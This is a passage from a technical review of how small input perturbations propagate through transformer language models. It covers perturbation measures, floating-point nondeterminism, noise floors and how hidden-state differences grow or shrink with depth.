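Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of measure matters in *How Perturbations Propagate*. They damaged 300 sequences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, at rates of 5%, 30% and 50%. They used six kinds of damage: replacing characters, tokens or words at random, imitating keyboard typos, substituting synonyms, and shuffling the tokens within a stretch of text. They then ran the damaged sequences through four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba.

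For outputs they used two measures. The one they call output divergence compares generated texts rather than probability distributions. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other and divides by the length of the longer text. The other is negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives each token, so higher values mean that the model finds the text harder to predict. For the smallest GPT-2, the clean NLL was 3.92, and the damaged texts gave these averages:

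| Perturbation | Output divergence, 5% | Output divergence, 50% | NLL, 5% | NLL, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.544 | 0.932 | 6.10 | 6.73 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.514 | 0.852 | 5.91 | 6.96 |
| Random tokens | 0.179 | 0.669 | 4.81 | 10.24 |
| Random words | 0.205 | 0.661 | 4.67 | 8.56 |
| Synonyms | 0.130 | 0.543 | 4.21 | 6.07 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.111 | 0.507 | 4.37 | 6.93 |

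At 5%, the two measures nearly agree except on swaps between neighbours, but at 50% they differ. Random characters rank first on output divergence and fifth on NLL, while random tokens rank third and first. The exact NLL rank of random characters means little, because typos, shuffling and random characters are all within 0.25 of one another. Random characters and random tokens are much further apart on NLL, by 3.5, and their order is the reverse of their order on output divergence.

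The NLL for random characters even falls between 30% and 50% damage, from 7.21 to 6.73, while output divergence keeps rising. A likely reason, which the study doesn't test, is that heavily corrupted text breaks up into short tokens from a small set of letters, digits and punctuation marks, and GPT-2 can use the context to assign such tokens higher probability. Random tokens come from a vocabulary of about 50,000, for which even a uniform guess gives an NLL of 10.8.

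Chan and colleagues also computed CKA at each layer after removing the five channels with the highest variance. Random characters and typos gave the lowest similarity, and shuffling left it comparatively high. But they warn that this ordering partly reflects retokenisation. Only token replacement and shuffling keep the token count fixed. For the other four perturbations, they cut both texts to 128 tokens, which makes the matrices the same size but doesn't align the tokens in their rows. The scores for those four therefore combine real changes in representation with the misalignment described above. Even shuffling preserves token-by-token alignment only outside the shuffled stretch. They used only token replacement and shuffling for activation patching, which needs matching positions.

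Comparing model families requires a clean baseline. On clean text, the average NLL of the GPT-2 models was 0.592 higher than that of the Qwen models. With 5% of tokens replaced, it was 0.438 higher, so the damage raised GPT-2's NLL by 0.154 less than Qwen's. The scores on damaged text alone could suggest the opposite. Per-token scores are only roughly comparable between the two families because they use different tokenizers.

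In another experiment, they compared random replacements with replacements at the same positions that the HotFlip algorithm had chosen to raise the NLL. At a replacement rate of 30%, GPT-2's NLL was 11.0 with the chosen tokens and 8.5 with the random ones, and the chosen tokens did more damage in all six models. The size of an effect therefore depends on the replacement token as well as its position, and an experimenter who tries only one replacement can't tell whether its effect is typical. Because many tokens change at once at these rates, the study can't show how far the effect of any one edit travels.

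### Why identical calculations can give different answers

Computers store most numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. The order in which numbers are added can therefore change the total. Suppose a format keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first and then adding their sum to 1,230 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

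*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example with eight numbers whose true total is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produces 102 different totals. Each dot product in a transformer is a sum of hundreds or thousands of terms, so the order of addition can change the result in many places.

In ordinary inference, running exactly the same batch again normally gives the same result to the last bit, according to Thinking Machines. A graphics processor (GPU) does many additions at once, and they finish in an unpredictable sequence, but operations that depend on this sequence are rare in a model's forward pass. Thinking Machines therefore rejects the common assumption that this is why the order of additions varies. In its test, multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times gave identical answers every time. *God Does Not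 Play Dice* (2026) likewise separates run-to-run variation, which it calls uncommon, from variation caused by the other prompts in the batch.

A GPU may add the numbers for a prompt in a different order when the prompt runs alone than when it runs with fifteen others, even though no information passes between the prompts. With many rows to process, the GPU can give each core complete sums to do. With few rows, that would leave some cores idle, so the software divides each sum among several cores and combines the partial totals at the end. *LLM-42* (2026) describes this strategy, called split-K for matrix multiplication, and notes that normalisation and attention also involve sums of this kind. In another test by Thinking Machines, one row of a matrix product differed by up to 1,669 depending on whether the row was multiplied alone or with 2,047 others. The terms in those sums were as large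 as a million, and many cancelled.

Stored keys and values can have a similar effect. Suppose an attention program handles tokens in blocks of 32 and processes stored tokens separately from new ones. A sequence of 128 tokens fills four blocks if all of them are new. If 80 are already stored, those take three blocks and the other 48 take two, so the program adds five partial results instead of four. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) lists changing batches and stored prefixes as reasons that SGLang, a program for serving models, can give different outputs for the same prompt.

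If the clean and edited prompts have the same number of tokens and run one at a time on the same machine, the states at positions before the edit should normally go through identical operations in the same order, so their differences should be exactly zero. Even in a model with a perfect mask, these differences can be nonzero if the two prompts run in batches of different sizes or if only one of them uses stored keys and values. Running the first i−1 tokens alone, as in the mask test of the previous section, can have the same effect because a shorter input changes the shape of the matrices. In a mixture-of-experts model, the edit itself can change how many tokens reach each expert, and so how the software carries out that expert's sums.

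Rounding also depends on the hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that two generations of GPU may use different programs for the same operation, and that their matrix units round differently internally. Both runs should therefore use the same type of GPU.

Engineers can remove the dependence on batches by making each operation add numbers in a fixed order. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most likely next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on his birthplace, with 992 continuing "Queens, New York" and 8 "New York City". When the order of addition was fixed, all 1,000 answers were the same. Fixing the order also made the model slower. In a separate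 timing test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42, even after some optimisation.

### How large the rounding differences are

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how much the batch size alone changes internal states. He ran three models on batches of 4, 8 and 16 prompts in three number formats. The main difference between the formats is the number of bits they use for a number's significant digits: 7 in bf16, 10 in fp16 and 23 in fp32. These are the median relative differences at the last prompt token:

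| Format | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.0049 |
| fp16 | 0.0017 | 0.0013 | no valid result |
| fp32 | 0 | 0 | 0.00000048 |

Going from bf16 to fp16 made the differences 7.8 times smaller in Llama and 7.7 times smaller in Qwen. This is close to the factor of 8 expected from rounding error, because fp16 has three more bits of precision, which make each rounding step 2³ = 8 times smaller. The Llama and Qwen runs in fp32 needed a larger GPU. Their zero differences show that the software on that machine happened to add numbers in the same order for all three batch sizes, and other setups may not. Gemma has no fp16 result because some of its internal values exceeded the format's maximum of about 65,500.

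If an edit changed a distant word's state by 0.5% in Gemma, the change would be no larger than the effect of using a different batch size in bf16, but about 10,000 times the noise in fp32. Many researchers run models in bf16 to save memory, so they may be unable to tell an edit's weak, distant effects from rounding error.

States from batches of 4 and 16 were no further apart than states from batches of 4 and 8, so the noise did not build up as the batch size changed. Each batch size acts like a fresh draw of random error, which no fixed correction can remove. The noise was only about 1.6 times as large in deeper layers as in an early one.

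CKA stayed close to 1 despite these differences. For Llama in bf16 it was 0.9999, although the relative difference was 1.3%. For Gemma it was lower, at 0.9988, although Gemma's relative difference was less than half as large. Gemma was therefore the noisier model by CKA but the less noisy one by relative difference.

The noise had much larger effects once the models began to generate text. In bf16, changing the batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of prompts, and by the twentieth token 25% of the pairs were on different tokens. In fp32, none of the generated tokens Khatri compared differed. When two runs process different tokens, the relative difference in an early layer jumps to around 1, hundreds of times the rounding noise. Experimenters should therefore compare states on a fixed text that both runs receive as input, or on a continuation they supply to both.

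### Nudges close to the limit of precision

Rounding makes it harder to estimate a Jacobian by nudging an embedding and dividing the resulting change by the size of the nudge. Smaller nudges give better estimates in exact arithmetic, but on a computer a small enough nudge is lost in rounding error.

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, explored this limit in Llama-3.1-8B and in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They moved an input embedding x by a distance ε in a direction v of length 1 and computed

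$$D(\varepsilon, v) = \frac{\lVert f(x + \varepsilon v) - f(x) \rVert}{\varepsilon},$$

where f gives the final hidden state, just before the unembedding matrix. As ε shrinks, D should settle at the length of the Jacobian times v. For directions they used the Jacobian's singular vectors, which are perpendicular to one another and each have their own stretching factor. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the factors ranged from 615 down to almost zero.

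With ε = 0.1 in Llama, directions with larger factors gave larger responses. With ε = 10⁻¹⁰, this ordering disappeared, and singular vectors with very different factors, single coordinates and a random direction all gave similar, very large values of D.

Islam and colleagues divide the behaviour into three regimes. In the constant regime, the nudge is so small that rounding removes it, and the output stays the same to the last bit. In the chaotic regime, rounding leaves some of the nudge, but rounding error determines the response. In the signal-dominated regime, the nudge is large enough that the model's actual sensitivity outweighs the rounding. In fp32, the largest nudge that left the output unchanged was around 10⁻¹⁰ in all 4,096 singular directions, regardless of their stretching factors. The boundaries between regimes moved to larger nudges with bf16 and to smaller ones with 64-bit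 numbers.

The spacing of floating-point numbers may explain the collapse. Near 0.01, neighbouring fp32 numbers are about 10⁻⁹ apart. A nudge of length 10⁻¹⁰ spread over 4,096 entries would change a typical entry by about 10⁻¹², so most entries round back to their old values. A few very small entries do change, but by whole floating-point steps rather than by the amount v specifies. The perturbation that reaches the first layer is therefore largely unrelated to the intended direction.

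The most striking numbers in the study come from a sweep. The researchers increased ε in tiny steps, recorded the final state $m_i$ at each one and computed the slope between neighbours:

$$I_i = \frac{\lVert m_i - m_{i-1} \rVert}{\varepsilon_i - \varepsilon_{i-1}}$$

The experiment used 100 prompts from each of two datasets for Llama and 10 from each for GPT-OSS. In all four combinations of model and dataset, the median instability was zero, while the mean was between 2.6 × 10⁵ and 8.8 × 10⁶, because most steps changed nothing and a few produced sudden jumps.

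Much of that mean comes from dividing by a tiny step. In an invented sweep of 100 steps, each 10⁻¹² wide, where the state jumps once by 0.0001 and otherwise stays still, the slope at the jump is 10⁸, the mean slope is 10⁶ and the median is zero. With equal steps, the mean is the total distance the state moves divided by the width of the sweep, so a narrower sweep around the same jump would give a larger mean for the same model. Islam and colleagues note that a tiny step turns a small jump into an enormous slope. Over the actual sweeps, the final state never moved further than 0.015 from its starting point, and in three of the four combinations it stayed within 0.0004. These results are good evidence of abrupt rounding effects, but they don't show that invisible changes to the input routinely produce large changes inside the model.

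The jumps can still change an output when two tokens are almost tied. The researchers constructed such a tie and mapped the top token over a grid of nudges no larger than 10⁻⁸ along each axis. About 16% of pairs of neighbouring grid points had different top tokens. This sensitivity to near-ties also makes generated text a poor measure of small differences.

Averaging over random nudges of about 10⁻⁹ can recover a usable slope. In one test, the estimate for the most sensitive direction fell from over 900 to about 600 with ten samples and then stayed there, close to the true value of 615. Another option is a larger ε, up to the point where the response stops scaling with the size of the edit. Swapping one word for another moves the embedding many orders of magnitude more than these nudges do, so the chaotic regime is mainly a problem for estimated derivatives. Even so, a word swap's effects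 far from the edit can be weak enough to get lost in ordinary rounding noise.

### Setting a noise floor

The noise floor is the difference between runs of an identical prompt, and it depends on the model, hardware, number format, layer and position. An experimenter can measure it in four steps.

1. Run the clean prompt twice under identical conditions, with the same machine, software and batch. The difference will usually be exactly zero. If it isn't, look for a random component such as dropout, or for an operation that adds numbers in no fixed order. A zero here doesn't mean that rounding can be ignored, because both runs make the same errors and the subtraction cancels them. After an edit, later positions hold different numbers, which round differently, and the errors no longer cancel.

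2. Run the clean prompt in batches of several sizes and with different companions, in the format that the experiment will use. Record the relative difference between runs at every position and layer. Do the same for any other measure in the experiment, such as KL divergence, since a floor for one measure can't be converted directly into a floor for another.

3. Raise the precision, for example from bf16 to fp32, and repeat both the batch test and the comparison between clean and edited prompts. Rounding noise should shrink sharply, as it did by a factor of about 10,000 for Gemma, while a real effect of the edit should stay about the same size. A prefix difference that does not shrink suggests a leaking mask or tokens competing for experts. Higher precision is not a guarantee, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out, because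 no floating-point format can represent every number exactly.

4. Set the threshold above the noise measured at the same layer and position, and allow for the number of comparisons. In the 150-token example, 4,193 difference vectors can be nonzero. A threshold that noise exceeds 1% of the time would flag about 42 of them by chance, so the largest difference over many repeats is a safer choice than the 99th percentile. Then check that all the prefix differences in the real experiment fall below the threshold. Noise may be greater at later positions, where attention adds up more terms, so a clean prefix does not validate the threshold everywhere.

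Suppose, with invented numbers, that the state at "language" differs by 1.1% between the clean and edited runs in bf16, but changing the batch size alone produces differences of up to 1.2%, so the result is inconclusive. Suppose also that in fp32, changing the batch size produces differences below 0.0001%. If the clean and edited runs differ by 0.9% in fp32, the edit did change that state. If they also differ by less than 0.0001%, the original 1.1% was rounding error, and any effect of the edit at that position is too small to detect in either format.

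## How differences grow or shrink with depth

A small change to the input of a trained transformer can be several hundred times as long by the output if it is in the most sensitive direction, but most changes grow far less. In some models, the difference stops growing partway through the layers and shrinks before the output. Growth also tends to be smaller when measured relative to the size of the hidden states than in absolute terms.

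### What random networks predict

The idea that differences either grow or shrink at a steady rate comes from the theory of random networks. In 2016, Poole and colleagues worked out how far apart two similar inputs end up in a wide, fully connected network with random weights. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, retells the result in a review that applies the mathematics of vibrating and chaotic systems to language models. The outcome depends on one multiplier:

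$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2 \; \mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{Q^*}\,G)^2\big]$$

Here φ is each neuron's nonlinear function, φ′ is its slope, and $\sigma_w^2$ sets the variance of the random weights. The inputs to the neurons behave like a standard normal variable G multiplied by $\sqrt{Q^*}$, where $Q^*$ is the value their mean square settles to after a few layers.

A layer multiplies each entry of a small difference by the slope at that neuron, which scales the squared length by the average squared slope. The random weights then scale it by $\sigma_w^2$. The product of these two factors is χ₁, so each layer multiplies the squared distance between the two inputs by χ₁ and the distance itself by √χ₁. If χ₁ is 0.81, the distance shrinks by 10% per layer, and about 4% of it is left after 30 layers. If χ₁ is 1.21, the distance grows by 10% per layer and is about 17 times as large after 30 layers. For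 the common ReLU function, whose slope is 1 for half of the inputs and 0 for the rest, χ₁ is $\sigma_w^2/2$, so small differences shrink when $\sigma_w^2$ is below 2 and grow when it is above 2.

Also in 2016, Schoenholz and colleagues showed that signals travel furthest when χ₁ is close to 1, and that very deep networks of this kind can only be trained near that boundary. The theory was therefore useful for choosing starting weights, but it describes a trained transformer much less well.

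Residual connections change how a difference grows or shrinks with depth, even before training. If a sublayer has random weights, the change in its output is on average perpendicular to the difference already in the residual stream, so their squared lengths add and the difference tends to grow. But normalisation divides by the length of the state, which also grows, so each layer adds proportionally less than the one before. If layer ℓ multiplied the squared difference by 1 + 1/ℓ, 30 layers would multiply it by 31, whereas doubling it at every layer would multiply it by about a billion. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) cites a 2017 result of this kind, in which residual connections turn exponential growth or decay into much slower polynomial change.

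Differences between tokens also change with depth differently in trained models than in models with random weights. Farid scaled each token's state in GPT-2 to length 1 and measured the length of their average, which is 1 if all the states point the same way. With random weights, this length rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the 12 layers, much as an idealised model of attention predicts. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. The test compares different tokens in one prompt rather than two runs, but it suggests that results for random weights may not apply to trained models.

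### The largest stretch per layer

For a trained model, the rate of growth has to be measured. The usual tool is the Lyapunov exponent, which in the study of chaos gives the long-run rate at which nearby trajectories separate. A transformer has a fixed and fairly small number of layers, so only a finite-time version makes sense. Write $B_\ell$ for the Jacobian of layer ℓ alone, computed at the states of the clean run. Then

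$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{L} \log \sigma_{\max}\big(B_L B_{L-1} \cdots B_1\big),$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$, the largest singular value, is the greatest factor by which a matrix can lengthen any vector. With natural logarithms, an exponent of 0.5 means that the most stretched nudge grows by an average factor of 1.65 per layer. A nudge of length 0.001 would reach length 1 after about 14 layers at that rate.

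The Jacobians depend on the states, so the exponent can differ between prompts. Farid, Storm and colleagues (2023) found that in trained classifiers, the largest exponents lie along ridges in input space that separate classes. Measuring the exponent on a few prompts may therefore miss the inputs where the model is most sensitive.

### What each part of a layer does to a difference

Jaca and colleagues computed Jacobians for the separate parts of a layer in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 28-layer reasoning model. They got qualitatively the same results on Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft.

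Normalisation is the simplest part. Leaving out its learned scaling weights, RMSNorm for a state x with D entries has the Jacobian

$$J_{\text{RMS}} = \frac{\sqrt{D}}{\lVert x \rVert}\left(I - \frac{x x^{\top}}{\lVert x \rVert^2}\right).$$

The bracket removes any part of the difference that lies along the state, and the fraction in front rescales the perpendicular part that remains. For a state with 1,536 entries and length 100, the fraction is 0.39, so normalisation shrinks the difference. If the length is 20 instead, the fraction is 1.96, so the perpendicular part nearly doubles. Jaca and colleagues describe normalisation as the component that counteracts expansion. This is right once the states have become long, but it may not hold in early layers, where they may still be short.

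The team measured the MLP's largest stretch and its average squared stretch over random directions. The largest stretch was above 1 in every layer. The average was above 1 in all but the first few layers, and both rose towards the end of the network. These figures are measured from the MLP's normalised input, so they don't include the effect of normalisation. If normalisation multiplies a difference by 0.39 and the MLP then doubles it, the MLP adds a change only 0.78 times as long as the original difference.

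Attention responds to an edit in two ways. If X holds the states that enter a head and A its attention weights, a small change δX alters the output by

$$\delta Y = (\delta A)\, X W_V W_O + A\, (\delta X)\, W_V W_O.$$

The second term averages the changes in the value vectors using the old attention weights. At any one position, this average can't be longer than the largest of those changes, apart from the effect of the matrices $W_V W_O$. The first term comes from changes in the attention weights and can be much larger. If a head moves 10% of its attention from one token to another, and their value vectors are 10 units apart, its output moves by 1 unit, however small the difference that caused the shift. This term vanishes if a head puts all its attention on one token. In the model studied, the entropy of the attention weights, which measures how spread out they are, stayed between 40% and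 80% of its maximum.

The largest factor by which attention stretched a change, measured over a whole sequence of N tokens, was also above 1 in every layer and grew roughly in proportion to √N. Jaca and colleagues attribute this to the way attention multiplies states together, but plain copying can give the same pattern. If all N positions take their value from position 1, a change of length 1 at position 1 appears N times in the output, so the total length of the change is √N. Measures that add up all positions therefore count the spread of a change to more positions as growth.

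Finally, the residual connection adds a sublayer's response to the difference that is already there. For a difference δ and a sublayer with Jacobian $J_F$, including its normalisation, the new squared length is

$$\lVert \delta + J_F \delta \rVert^2 = \lVert \delta \rVert^2 + \lVert J_F \delta \rVert^2 + 2\, \delta^{\top} J_F \delta.$$

Suppose δ has length 1 and the response has length 0.5. Their sum has length 1.5 if they point the same way, 1.12 if they are perpendicular and 0.5 if they point in opposite directions. Even a response of length 1.5 would halve the difference if it pointed the opposite way. We therefore can't predict whether the difference in the residual stream will grow just from knowing that attention and MLPs can stretch a vector.

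### Layers that stretch more and more during training

Farid measured whole layers in two small Pythia models. Pythia's developers published checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at many points in training. He used eleven checkpoints of Pythia-70M, which has 6 layers, and six of Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers. Each measurement covered the states of a 16-token context, and he averaged over eight prompts.

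For each layer, he estimated the largest stretch and subtracted the growth in the length of the states:

$$\tilde\Lambda_\ell = \log \sigma_{\max}(B_\ell) - \log \frac{\lVert h^{\ell} \rVert}{\lVert h^{\ell-1} \rVert}$$

Here $h^\ell$ is the states at all 16 positions together. He also computed Λ for the whole stack of layers, without subtracting anything. He then divided the logarithm of the whole stack's largest stretch by the sum of the logarithms of the separate layers' largest stretches to get a third number, κ. It would be 1 if every layer passed its most stretched direction on to the next layer's most sensitive one.

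| | 70M, untrained | 70M, trained | 160M, untrained | 160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean relative exponent per layer | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Whole-stack exponent Λ | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| κ | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Largest stretch of the whole stack | 185 | 735 | 220 | 1,050 |
| Product of the layers' largest stretches | 2,400 | 9 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁴ | 5 × 10¹³ |

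The last two rows are calculated from the others. For the trained 70M model, six layers at 1.1 give a total exponent of 6.6, and $e^{6.6}$ is about 735. Dividing 6.6 by κ gives 18.3 for the sum of the layers' separate exponents, and $e^{18.3}$ is about 90 million. Because κ is rounded, these products are approximate, by up to a factor of about two in the trained 160M model. The sum of 18.3 is more than six times the relative exponent of 2.32 because relative exponents leave out the growth of the states.

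Training therefore made the individual layers much more sensitive but had far less effect on the stack as a whole. In the 70M model, Λ stayed between 1.11 and 1.18 from step 4,000 onwards, less than 3% of the way through training. The exponents of the individual layers, however, were still rising at the last checkpoint. The relative exponent of the last layer first fell, from 0.53 to 0.22 by step 128, before it rose.

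The same figures give a rough estimate of growth relative to the states. In the trained 70M model, the relative exponents add up to 13.9, which is 4.4 less than 18.3, so the states must have become about $e^{4.4}$, or 80, times longer between the embeddings and the final layer. Dividing 735 by 80 shows that the most sensitive direction grew about ninefold relative to the states over the whole network. Given the rounding, the factor could be anywhere from 4 to 12, and the same calculation for the 160M model gives between 2 and 8. One very long state, such as that of an attention sink, can dominate the combined length, so the factor for an ordinary token may be different.

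These are small models with short prompts, and Farid leaves open whether larger ones behave the same way. He also estimated each largest stretch by power iteration, which repeatedly applies the Jacobian and approaches the true value from below. He used ten repetitions per estimate, so some values may be too low. For a loose comparison with a larger model, Islam and colleagues found a largest stretching factor of 615 in Llama-3.1-8B, which is an exponent of only 0.2 per layer over 32 layers. That factor comes from one prompt and isn't quite the same quantity, but the total stretch is similar to those of the trained Pythia models even though Llama has far more layers.

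### Why the worst cases do not multiply

Large stretches in successive layers can fail to compound. Suppose two layers each multiply the part of their input along a direction a by 9, then add the result to the input along a perpendicular direction b. The first layer turns a change of length 1 along a into a + 9b, which has a length of about 9. This still has only 1 unit along a, so the second layer adds another 9b. The result is a + 18b, which has a length of about 18. If the second layer had instead multiplied the part along b by 9 and added the result along a third direction, perpendicular to both, the length would have been about 82.

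*Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the fall in κ. It compared the Jacobians of different layers in 38 language models and found that the directions they stretched most were aligned. In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, this alignment increased throughout training. Across base models, stronger alignment was associated with higher benchmark scores (R² = 0.75).

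The two results measure different things and can both be true. Aubry and colleagues tested whether two layers respond to the same input directions and whether they write to the same output directions. The toy layers above would get a perfect score, since both respond to a and write to b. But stretches multiply only if one layer's output direction matches the next layer's input direction. Aubry and colleagues show that growth is exponential when each layer's input and output directions also coincide, but this condition is an extra assumption. They also left out the residual connection and looked at how one token's state affects a single token's state, while Farid included both the residual connection and all 16 positions. Model size could matter too, since their Pythia models are at least 40 times as large as his.

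Whether a layer's input and output directions coincide may depend on its depth. According to Jaca and colleagues' summary, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) found that in large trained models, early layers have strongly non-normal Jacobians that rotate vectors, while late layers have nearly symmetric ones. The toy layers are also non-normal, because they respond to one direction and write to another. A symmetric Jacobian keeps each direction it stretches on the same line. If neighbouring late layers also share these directions, their stretches can multiply. The same study reports that perturbations occupy fewer effective directions as depth increases, so a difference could grow along a few directions in the late layers and fade along the rest.

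### The direction an actual edit takes

Swapping "greatest" for "best" fixes the direction of the initial difference, so the largest stretch is only an upper limit on how much a small step in that direction can grow.

The gap between that limit and typical behaviour can be large. Sixteen states of 512 entries each have 8,192 entries in total. Suppose a network stretches one direction in this 8,192-dimensional space by a factor of 735 and leaves all the others unchanged. A random change of length 1 typically has a component of about 0.011 along the stretched direction, so it comes out with a length of about 8. The network therefore amplifies a change 735 times in the worst direction, but only about 8 times in a typical one.

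The difference between two words is neither the worst direction nor a random one. Training shapes the embeddings and the layers together, so the model may be unusually sensitive to this difference or may largely ignore it, and its effect has to be measured by running the edit.

The size of the swap also limits how much a difference can grow. If two states have equal length, their relative difference can't exceed 2, and it is about 1.4 if they are perpendicular. Unrelated tokens can start close to 1.4 at the edit position, which leaves the relative difference little room to grow there. At every later position, the difference starts at zero and can only go up at first. For the same pair of runs, a plot of the edit position may therefore show the difference shrinking while a plot of the last position shows it growing.

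### Three accounts of what happens with depth

In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025), Conti, Astruc and colleagues tested token replacements on 500 film reviews, using a 12-layer BERT model fine-tuned to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They replaced tokens with their nearest neighbours in the vocabulary, by cosine similarity, and kept the five replacements in each review that moved the embeddings least. Most of these involved punctuation or numbers. The average distance between the original and changed versions of a review grew from layer to layer, except at the last layer, where it fell.

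Longer states can't easily explain this growth, because BERT normalises the state after each sublayer, which limits its length. Spreading might explain some of it, because an edit can reach every position after one BERT layer. The distance between two whole reviews can therefore grow even if no single position's difference does. Conti and colleagues attribute the fall at the last layer to fine-tuning, which adapts that layer to the classification task, but they didn't test this with a BERT model that hadn't been fine-tuned. They also chose the mildest swaps they could find, so the results may not apply to swaps that change the meaning.

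Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, reached a different conclusion: shallow layers mostly shrink a disturbance, and deep layers enlarge it. They used a 40-layer model that they call Qwen2-14B. After layer 10, 20, 30 or 39, they changed a single entry of one token's state, either by 0.01 or by 1% of its value, and recorded how every entry changed in the next layer. Each entry then got its own "quasi-Lyapunov exponent":

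$$\lambda_{j} = \ln \frac{|\text{change in entry } j|}{|\text{size of the nudge}|}$$

They called an entry convergent if this value was negative and divergent if it was positive. Their heatmaps for the prompt "Cats are animals" show mostly convergent entries after the shallow layers and many divergent ones after the deep layers.

Measuring each entry separately in this way can hide growth. A state in this model has 5,120 entries. If each one changed by 5% of the nudge, every exponent would be about −3 and the whole map would look convergent, but the total change at that position would be 0.05 × √5,120, or about 3.6 times the nudge. When responses are evenly spread, the total change exceeds the nudge once each entry changes by more than about 1.4% of it. The heatmaps are therefore good evidence that individual responses get larger in deep layers, but not that shallow layers shrink a disturbance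 as a whole.

Jaca and colleagues studied separate sublayers and also measured the total length of a difference through the full network. They made small random changes to one token's embedding and found that the resulting difference grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, its length was almost exactly proportional to the size of the initial change (fitted exponent 0.993 ± 0.007), so the Jacobian predicted it well at this scale. For the smallest changes, fp16 rounding kept the difference from shrinking below a minimum length.

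| Study | What changed | What was measured | Course with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | Infinitesimal nudge in the most sensitive direction | Combined length over all positions, per layer and for the stack | Every trained layer stretches strongly, the stack much less |
| Conti and colleagues | A token, to its nearest neighbour | Distance between two whole reviews | Rises until the last layer, then falls |
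| Li and colleagues | One entry of a state partway up | Each entry's response one layer later | Mostly shrinks after shallow layers, often grows after deep ones |
| Jaca and colleagues | A token's embedding, in small random directions | Length of the difference | Rises, levels off, then falls |

The last two rows seem to conflict mainly because the two studies measured different things. In the early layers, Li and colleagues saw small responses in single entries, which can add up to the growth in total length that Jaca and colleagues saw. Near the output, Li and colleagues tested how one layer responds to a new small change along a single axis. The difference that Jaca and colleagues followed had already passed through more than 20 layers by then, and it need not have pointed in a direction that the next layer would stretch. Jaca and colleagues also found that the MLPs stretched most in the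 final layers, even though the total difference was shrinking there.

Jaca and colleagues suggest that the final contraction occurs as the model's next-token prediction becomes sharper, but they don't test this. Many libraries apply the final normalisation to the last state they return but not to the others, which can produce a sudden drop or rise at the end of the curve. Anyone repeating the experiment should check whether their software does this.

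### Damping and compensation

A difference can shrink relative to the state even if no layer reduces it, because the state itself can grow. In the model that Li and colleagues studied, the length of the states grew by about 8% per layer between layers 10 and 38, so a difference of constant length would lose half its relative size in about nine layers. They also found that MLP outputs contributed about 56% of the final state, attention outputs 44%, and the original embedding 0.0009%. The original embedding difference is therefore negligible in the final state, and any sizeable difference there must come from sublayers whose outputs changed in response to the edit.

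One example from BERT shows the same fading. Conti and colleagues looked up the vocabulary embeddings closest to the state at the word "ashamed". The closest was still "ashamed" after layer 9, but after layer 11 the word was no longer among the five closest.

Sometimes a large internal difference has little effect on the output. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (Yoo, 2026) replaced a layer's output with an approximation that treated each token separately, then ran the remaining layers as usual. In the group with the largest errors, a linear approximation missed the true state by 62% of its length, but the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions was only 0.0075. An approximation by a small neural network had a similar error, 57%, but only a third of the divergence, 0.0025. How well error size predicts the effect on the output also depends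 on the model. The rank correlation between the two was 0.906 in Pythia-70M but 0.321 in DistilGPT2. A small output change doesn't prove that later layers removed the error, since the error may have survived in directions that barely affect the logits.

A model can absorb only a limited amount of disturbance. When Li and colleagues set the smallest 5% of entries in every layer's output to zero, accuracy on 11,528 multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%. They take this as a sign of chaos, in which tiny differences grow until they dominate. But their procedure disturbs the model again at every layer, so the damage could build up even if each disturbance shrank in later layers.

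Later layers may also compensate for a disturbance, and experimenters often look for this by removing parts of a model. Farid cites a 2024 study by Lad and colleagues, in which deleting or swapping middle layers did much less harm than changing the first or last ones. This could be because later layers compensated, because other layers were already doing the same work, or because the deleted layer mattered little for the text being processed.

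Normalisation can produce what looks like compensation without any learned response. Suppose a state has a component of 6 written by one sublayer and a perpendicular component of 8 written by all the others, for a total length of 10. Normalising the state to length 1 scales the components to 0.6 and 0.8. Deleting the sublayer that wrote the 6 raises the other normalised component from 0.8 to 1. The other sublayers' contribution to the next computation's input is then 25% larger, although none of them has changed its output.

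Comparing the clean and edited runs can show whether the relative difference falls because later sublayers cancel the difference or because the states get longer. For each later sublayer, the comparison subtracts the clean output from the edited output and measures the component of the result along the difference already in the residual stream. If that existing difference has length 10 and the component is −4, the sublayer has cancelled 40% of the difference in that direction. If the components stay near zero while the relative difference falls, the difference is still there and the states are getting longer.

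## How a difference moves from one position to others

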